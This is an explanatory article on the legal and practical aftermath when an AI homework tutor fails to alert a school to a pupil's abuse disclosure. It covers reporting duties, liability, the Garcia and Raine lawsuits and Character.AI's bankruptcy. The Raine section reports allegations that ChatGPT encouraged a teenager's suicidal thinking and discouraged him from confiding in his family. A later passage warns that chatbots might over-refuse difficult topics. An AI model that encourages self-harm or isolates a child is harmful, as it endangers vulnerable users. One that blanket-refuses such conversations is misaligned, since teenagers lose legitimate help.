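The school also has to look for other children it has missed. The tutor handles about 1,000 sessions a school day, so if alerts stopped on Monday morning, about 3,000 sessions would have run without them by Wednesday evening. At the rate assumed earlier, about six would have contained a real concern. Reading them all at three minutes each would take 150 hours. Instead, the supplier can run the stored conversations through a version of its alert software that it knows works, set to a low threshold. Staff then read the flagged conversations, starting with those of pupils on the safeguarding lead's list.

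An injured child in England can usually start a claim for compensation until their 21st birthday. That is more than seven years away for this pupil, but the EU's AI Act normally requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for only six months. The school should keep the file on a serious incident until the time for a claim has passed, but it shouldn't store every pupil's conversations for years.

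Schools sometimes delay an apology for fear of admitting fault. In England and Wales, an apology isn't by itself an admission of negligence under the Compensation Act 2006, so the head teacher can apologise promptly.

Without a public account, a school's AI failure is unlikely to reach the public catalogues of AI incidents. A useful account gives the type of fault, the software version, how staff discovered the problem and what fixed it. It leaves out the pupil's age, words and family circumstances, since classmates could identify the pupil from very few details. The school should wait to publish until the police and social workers agree that publication won't interfere with their work, but it can ask the supplier to warn other customers the same day.

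### Reporting duties

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Data protection law separately requires both Irish and English schools to report personal data breaches.

| What happened | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident with a high-risk AI system in the EU | Provider, to the national market surveillance authority | As soon as it establishes a likely link to the system, and within 15 days of learning of the incident (10 for a death) |
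| The same incident, identified by a deployer | Deployer, to the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately |
| Serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Model developer, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |
| Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | Controller, to the data protection regulator; a processor must tell the controller | 72 hours for the controller; without undue delay for the processor |
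| Personal data breach likely to put people at high risk | Controller, to the people affected | Without undue delay |

Most AI homework tutors aren't high-risk under the AI Act, so the AI Act duties in the table wouldn't normally require an Irish school to report that a tutor had missed a child's disclosure.

A missed alert isn't automatically a data breach, because it may not involve any lost or leaked data. But if the alert went to the private phone of someone who no longer works at the school, an outsider has received a child's disclosure of abuse. If the school discovers this at 10 a.m. on Thursday, the 72-hour reporting deadline is 10 a.m. on Sunday, since weekends count. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the EU deadline to 96 hours and limiting reports to high-risk breaches, so an Irish school should check which rule is in force.

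Schools have to report many AI failures because of what happened to the child rather than what went wrong with the software. In England, if a child dies or suffers serious harm and the council knows or suspects abuse or neglect, it must notify a national review panel within five working days. NHS organisations have a legal duty of candour, which requires them to tell patients or families about certain safety incidents. A clinic should report a faulty medical device through the medicines regulator's Yellow Card scheme.

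### Complaining without knowing who is at fault

The school should treat "The tutor didn't tell anyone about my child" as a complete complaint, because the family can't see the supplier's logs and may never have heard of the model developer. The school should pass the complaint to the companies itself and give the family one reply, and it should never tell them to take it up with the supplier.

State schools in England must have a complaints procedure, and a family who is still dissatisfied can go to the Department for Education. Complaints about a council's special needs or social care work usually go next to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, and those about NHS care go to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman. Since June 2026, organisations that control personal data have had to run a data protection complaints process and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days.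 The family can then go to the ICO. A claim that a school discriminated against a disabled pupil goes to a tribunal and must normally be made within six months.

In the EU, anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, which can investigate the supply chain far more easily than a parent can. Once the high-risk rules apply, people significantly affected by certain decisions made using high-risk systems can also ask the deployer to explain the system's role.

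Children need a way to complain that doesn't depend on a parent. Any trusted adult can write down what a child says, and a child in care in England is entitled to an advocate when complaining about the council. In the invented case, a reply posted home would reach the father who locked the pupil out, so the school should agree with the pupil and the social worker on where to send it.

The pupil can also ask the school for a copy of the conversation and the alert record. That request may matter more than the complaint, because it produces evidence even if no one admits a mistake.

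### One missed disclosure, three possible causes

There are six steps between the pupil's message and a member of staff, and each should leave a record. The tutor stores the message, the software scores it, the software creates an alert, the supplier sends the alert, the school's mail system accepts it, and someone opens it. Investigators look for the first missing or wrong record.

| Cause | What the records show | Who answers first | When others share responsibility |
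|---|---|---|---|
| The model changed without notice | The new model scored the message too low, so the software created no alert | Supplier | The developer, if it broke a promise to give notice; the school, if it knew of the change and skipped its retest |
| The supplier's alert wasn't delivered | The software created an alert, but sending it failed | Supplier | The school, if it ignored a long silence |
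| The school's contact details were out of date | An old mailbox accepted the alert, and nobody opened it | School | The supplier, if it ignored failure notices or made the details hard to change |

Suppose the alert software uses the developer's model to score each message, and the developer replaced that model on Monday. The supplier can check whether the change caused the missed alert by running the pupil's message through both versions 20 times each, since a model may give the same message different scores. If the old version raises an alert 18 times and the new one three times, the change probably caused the miss. If both versions usually miss the message, the weakness predates the change, and the supplier should have found it in testing.

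The supplier is still responsible to the school for its supply chain. It can try to recover its losses from the developer, but only if their contract required notice. Recovery shifts responsibility between the two companies but does not change what the supplier or the school owes the pupil.

If the alert wasn't delivered, the supplier's sending service failed, but the school may also be at fault if it wasn't checking how many alerts it received. Even at the stricter setting described earlier, the school expects about 32 alerts a week, or 6.4 a school day. If alerts arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of a day without any is e^(−6.4), or about one in 600, so staff had good reason to phone the supplier by Tuesday morning.

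Suppose the contacts were outdated because the school joined a group of academies over the October half-term and all its staff got new email addresses. The supplier's list still had the old addresses for the safeguarding lead, the deputy and the school office, so both backups failed along with the main contact. The school had sent a successful test alert in September but did not repeat it after the change. The supplier would have had no sign of trouble if the old mailboxes stayed open, but if the school had closed them, the supplier's system would have received failure notices and a careful supplier would have phoned.

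Two faults can also combine, for example if the new model labelled the message "same day" instead of "urgent" and the alert then went to an old mailbox. Investigators should consider what would have happened if only one fault had been corrected. The alert would still have sat unread with the right label, but someone should have read it before the pupil went home if it had gone to the right address. The outdated address was therefore decisive on Tuesday, but the supplier still has to fix the label because another child may need help sooner.

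The report should name the organisation that was responsible for each task and had the power to do it. If nobody had given the office administrator the task of updating the supplier's list, blaming them would create another moral crumple zone.

### Negligence, product liability and breach of statutory duty

To win a negligence claim, a family must show that the defendant owed the child a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused harm that the law compensates. A school clearly owes its pupils a duty. Following the national standards would help it show that it acted reasonably, but leaving alerts in a mailbox that nobody reads would count against it.

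Causation would be harder to prove. The night in the shed on Monday came before the pupil typed anything, so the missed alert didn't cause it. For the broken wrist on Wednesday, the family would have to show that staff or social workers would probably have prevented it if someone had read the alert on Tuesday.

Schools can't always escape liability by hiring a competent contractor. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the council, as education authority, could be liable for the contractor's negligence because it had delegated part of its own duty towards a vulnerable person in its care. A lawyer could argue that a school also delegates part of its duty when it relies on a supplier to watch for disclosures. No English court appears to have decided whether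 this argument applies to AI, and a judge might regard an AI tutor as equipment the school uses rather than as a delegation of its duty.

Negligence claims against councils over child protection can be difficult. The Supreme Court held in 2019 and 2023 that a council doesn't owe a child a duty of care merely because it investigates or monitors the family. If social workers left a child at risk because of a low risk score, the child might need to bring a human rights claim instead.

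In a product liability claim, the family has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to goods and electricity, and it is uncertain whether that includes an online chatbot. The Law Commission announced a review of this law in 2025.

People can sue for breach of statutory duty only if Parliament meant to give them that right. English courts have generally refused to find such a right in broad education and child protection duties, so the school's duty under section 175 is a weak basis for a claim. Data protection law, however, expressly allows compensation, including for distress. If the alert reached a former employee's phone, the pupil could have a data protection claim even without a broken wrist.

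Employers normally pay compensation for their employees' negligence at work, so a teacher or nurse who misses an alert is unlikely to have to pay it personally, though they may still face disciplinary action.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In February 2024, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III died by suicide after months of using Character.AI. Megan Garcia, his mother, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. On 21 May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case proceed (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*). At that stage a judge takes the allegations as true, so the court did not find that the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

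The judge, Anne Conway, made several decisions that could matter in later cases:

- The app was a product as far as Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms. It was not a product as far as they concerned ideas or expressions.
- The defendants had no custody of Sewell, but by releasing the app they had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. That was enough for a duty of care.
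- Garcia could also rely on a Florida criminal law against showing simulated sexual activity to children under 16. Americans call this kind of claim "negligence per se".
- Google could be liable as the maker of a component and for helping Character Technologies, because Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology and supplied specialised computing services.
- The company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but the judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

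She dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

The Google decision is encouraging for families who don't know which company to blame, since a firm further up the supply chain may have to defend itself too. But the decision depended on Google's unusually close involvement. It would not have been enough that the supplier used similar technology Google had made public, so a developer that sells the same model to thousands of suppliers might have a stronger defence.

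The alleged facts also show why watchful adults weren't enough. Sewell's parents saw him withdraw and took him to a therapist, but the therapist didn't know about Character.AI and attributed his problems to social media.

The parties settled before a trial could test any of this. According to ABC 17 News, a filing of 7 January 2026 shows an agreement with Character.AI, its founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms weren't immediately available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and allowed 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, dates the dismissal to October 2026, probably referring to the final order.

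The settlement gave the families certainty, but it left the law with one trial judge's preliminary ruling. Other courts can follow or ignore it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. Their claims include negligence, defective design and failure to warn. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that Adam got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

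Both accounts could be true. If the parents' figure is right, the software repeatedly detected the danger, but no person acted on it. A jury could find this negligent even if it accepted OpenAI's count.

Raine doesn't appear to have reached a verdict or a settlement, and similar suits are still being filed. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three more in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) identifies him as Mathias Habib, from Lebanon. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight American states also sued OpenAI in October.

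OpenAI denies that it owed a duty in at least one other case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what a gunman at Florida State University planned and had no duty to warn. A court might accept that argument about a stranger's crime and still find that the company owed a duty to a child who was talking to the chatbot.

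Garcia and Raine both concern products that teenagers used outside school or treatment, so the liability of schools and clinics remains largely untested. The reasoning in Garcia suggests that a family might establish a duty more easily against a school than against Character Technologies, because a school has charge of its pupils during the day. The parties would then argue about what a reasonable school does with an AI tool, and there is little precedent on that question. Many American state schools also have some legal immunity from such claims.

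### Suing under EU and Californian law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software and AI systems. A family can claim for physical injury and for medically recognised damage to psychological health, but not for distress alone. Each member state must write the rules into its own law.

Suppose the missed disclosure happened at the Irish school that uses the same tutor. If a model update caused it, the supplier couldn't defend itself by arguing that the tutor was safe when first sold, because the supplier remains responsible for updates within its control. The developer could be liable too, as the maker of a defective component. A failed alert service could also count as part of the product. But if the school let its contact details go out of date, the tutor may not have been defective, and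 the family would have to sue the school for negligence.

The Directive makes some of this easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect or a causal link that the family has shown to be likely. The father's cruelty wouldn't reduce the supplier's liability if a defect also caused the injury.

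It is less clear how courts will treat a chatbot's words. The Directive's introductory text excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, from the definition of a product. A supplier might argue that bad advice is information, while the family would say the software producing it is defective. Judge Conway made a similar distinction between design and ideas, but neither approach settles every case.

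The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped families sue anyone at fault, including a deployer, by giving them access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, letting courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. Families must therefore rely on ordinary national law when they sue schools and clinics, although they have new help against manufacturers.

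California's SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation of the law sue the operator of a companion chatbot directly. They can ask a court to order the operator to comply, and can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus reasonable legal fees. This makes smaller claims worth bringing. The right applies only if the chatbot counts as a companion chatbot and the operator broke one of the law's specific rules. It does not allow a claim against a school merely for using one.

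### When the company fails

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes its chief executive on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports more than $50 million of debt and emphasizes high development costs. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that lawsuits alone ruined the company.

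In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company sought to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. A buyer can then run the same chatbot without taking on the seller's debts. Families with unpaid claims must seek a share of the sale money alongside other creditors.

On 2 December the company announced the buyers in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC would pay more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, for the platform, the brand and the AI models, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney would pay $20 million for other assets, including a licence to the company's intellectual property. Neither sale is final, and the court is due to consider both on 7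 and 8 December.

The bids slightly exceed the reported minimum debt, but some creditors may still go unpaid. Bankruptcy costs and secured lenders are normally paid first, and unresolved injury claims could add to the debt. A child who hasn't yet connected an injury to the chatbot may also miss the deadline to file a claim.

State attorneys general were more worried about the records. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 of them moved to block the sale and counted 2.1 million minors' accounts among more than 21 million U.S. accounts. The company now says that no under-18 accounts or associated data will go to Smirks and Pangs. This is a real concession, but it depends on knowing which users are under 18. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, adds that the user privacy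 promises in the November sale contract would end when the sale closed.

Someone also has to decide what happens to the excluded records. Deleting them would protect children's privacy but could destroy evidence that a child needs for a later claim. A sealed archive under the court's control would be better for records connected to possible injuries.

Deleting conversations may not remove what a model learned from them. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models. Jones cites two cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy models trained on improperly obtained data. The demand is reasonable if the company broke the law, but destroying the models would leave less money for creditors, including injured families.

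If a supplier becomes insolvent, a school may have to pay the supplier's share of any compensation. Suppose an English court awards a pupil £50,000 and holds the supplier 80% responsible and the school 20%. Where both are liable for the same harm, the pupil can normally collect the full amount from either. A school that paid in full could recover £40,000 from the supplier, but if the supplier had no money, the school or its insurer would bear the entire £50,000. English law lets an injured person claim directly against an insolvent company's insurer, so before buying, the school should ask for proof of the supplier's insurance and check that it covers injuries the software causes.

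The school also stays accountable to the pupil if the provider sells the AI tutor before the family asks what went wrong, even if the new owner's staff know nothing about the incident.

### The case for a statutory duty of care

A statutory duty of care would require chatbot companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. In *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for such a duty to protect minors. The advocacy group notes that no federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children, and that companies can quietly abandon voluntary promises. It wants Congress to require both developers and deployers to conduct safety evaluations and publish the results.

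In October 2026, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" after finding that it didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. The advocacy group argues that a required risk assessment could have caught the problem before launch. That is plausible, since outside testers found it soon afterwards, but a company could also run a poor assessment and publish a reassuring summary.

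A statute could require tests and repairs before a child comes to harm, whereas a family can usually sue for negligence only afterward. Garcia suggests that negligence law already imposes a duty, but that ruling was preliminary, and OpenAI disputes such a duty in Florida.

Free speech is a more serious objection. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the American free speech organisation FIRE, criticises the judge's "cursory analysis" of the First Amendment. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, also argues that the ruling was wrong. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes the company's argument that courts have consistently dismissed similar claims against media companies, including claims over suicides, and finds much precedent for it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, stresses how provisional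 the judge's wording was.

These critics object to a court ruling, but their argument would also apply to a statute that made companies liable for lawful words. A vague duty could also lead companies to reduce their legal risk by blocking any mention of sex, sadness or self-harm. Gay or depressed teenagers might then lose a useful source of information.

A duty limited to design and process would be easier to defend. Congress could require companies to test how their chatbots respond to indirect signs of danger, provide a working way to report harm, limit features that encourage dependence, and have people act on serious alerts. A regulator could check these measures without deciding which ideas a teenager may read. Some free-speech problems would remain, because a test of crisis responses has to judge what the chatbot writes.

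Applying the duty to deployers also needs care. A school can keep its alert contacts up to date and staff its reviews, but it can't retrain the model. If a law held schools and developers to the same standard, schools might stop using helpful tools or sign contracts accepting risks they can't control.

The argument over the duty to test depends partly on evidence that nobody has yet. The case for required testing would be strong if it reduced harm without driving teenagers to less careful chatbots, but opponents would have a good point if companies mostly responded by refusing difficult conversations. Legislators could collect this evidence by requiring companies to report both the crises their chatbots miss and the conversations they refuse.

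Character.AI's bankruptcy adds a practical reason to require precautions before launch. A right to sue is worth little if the company has no money, so a statute should also require insurance or another source of compensation that remains available after the company fails.
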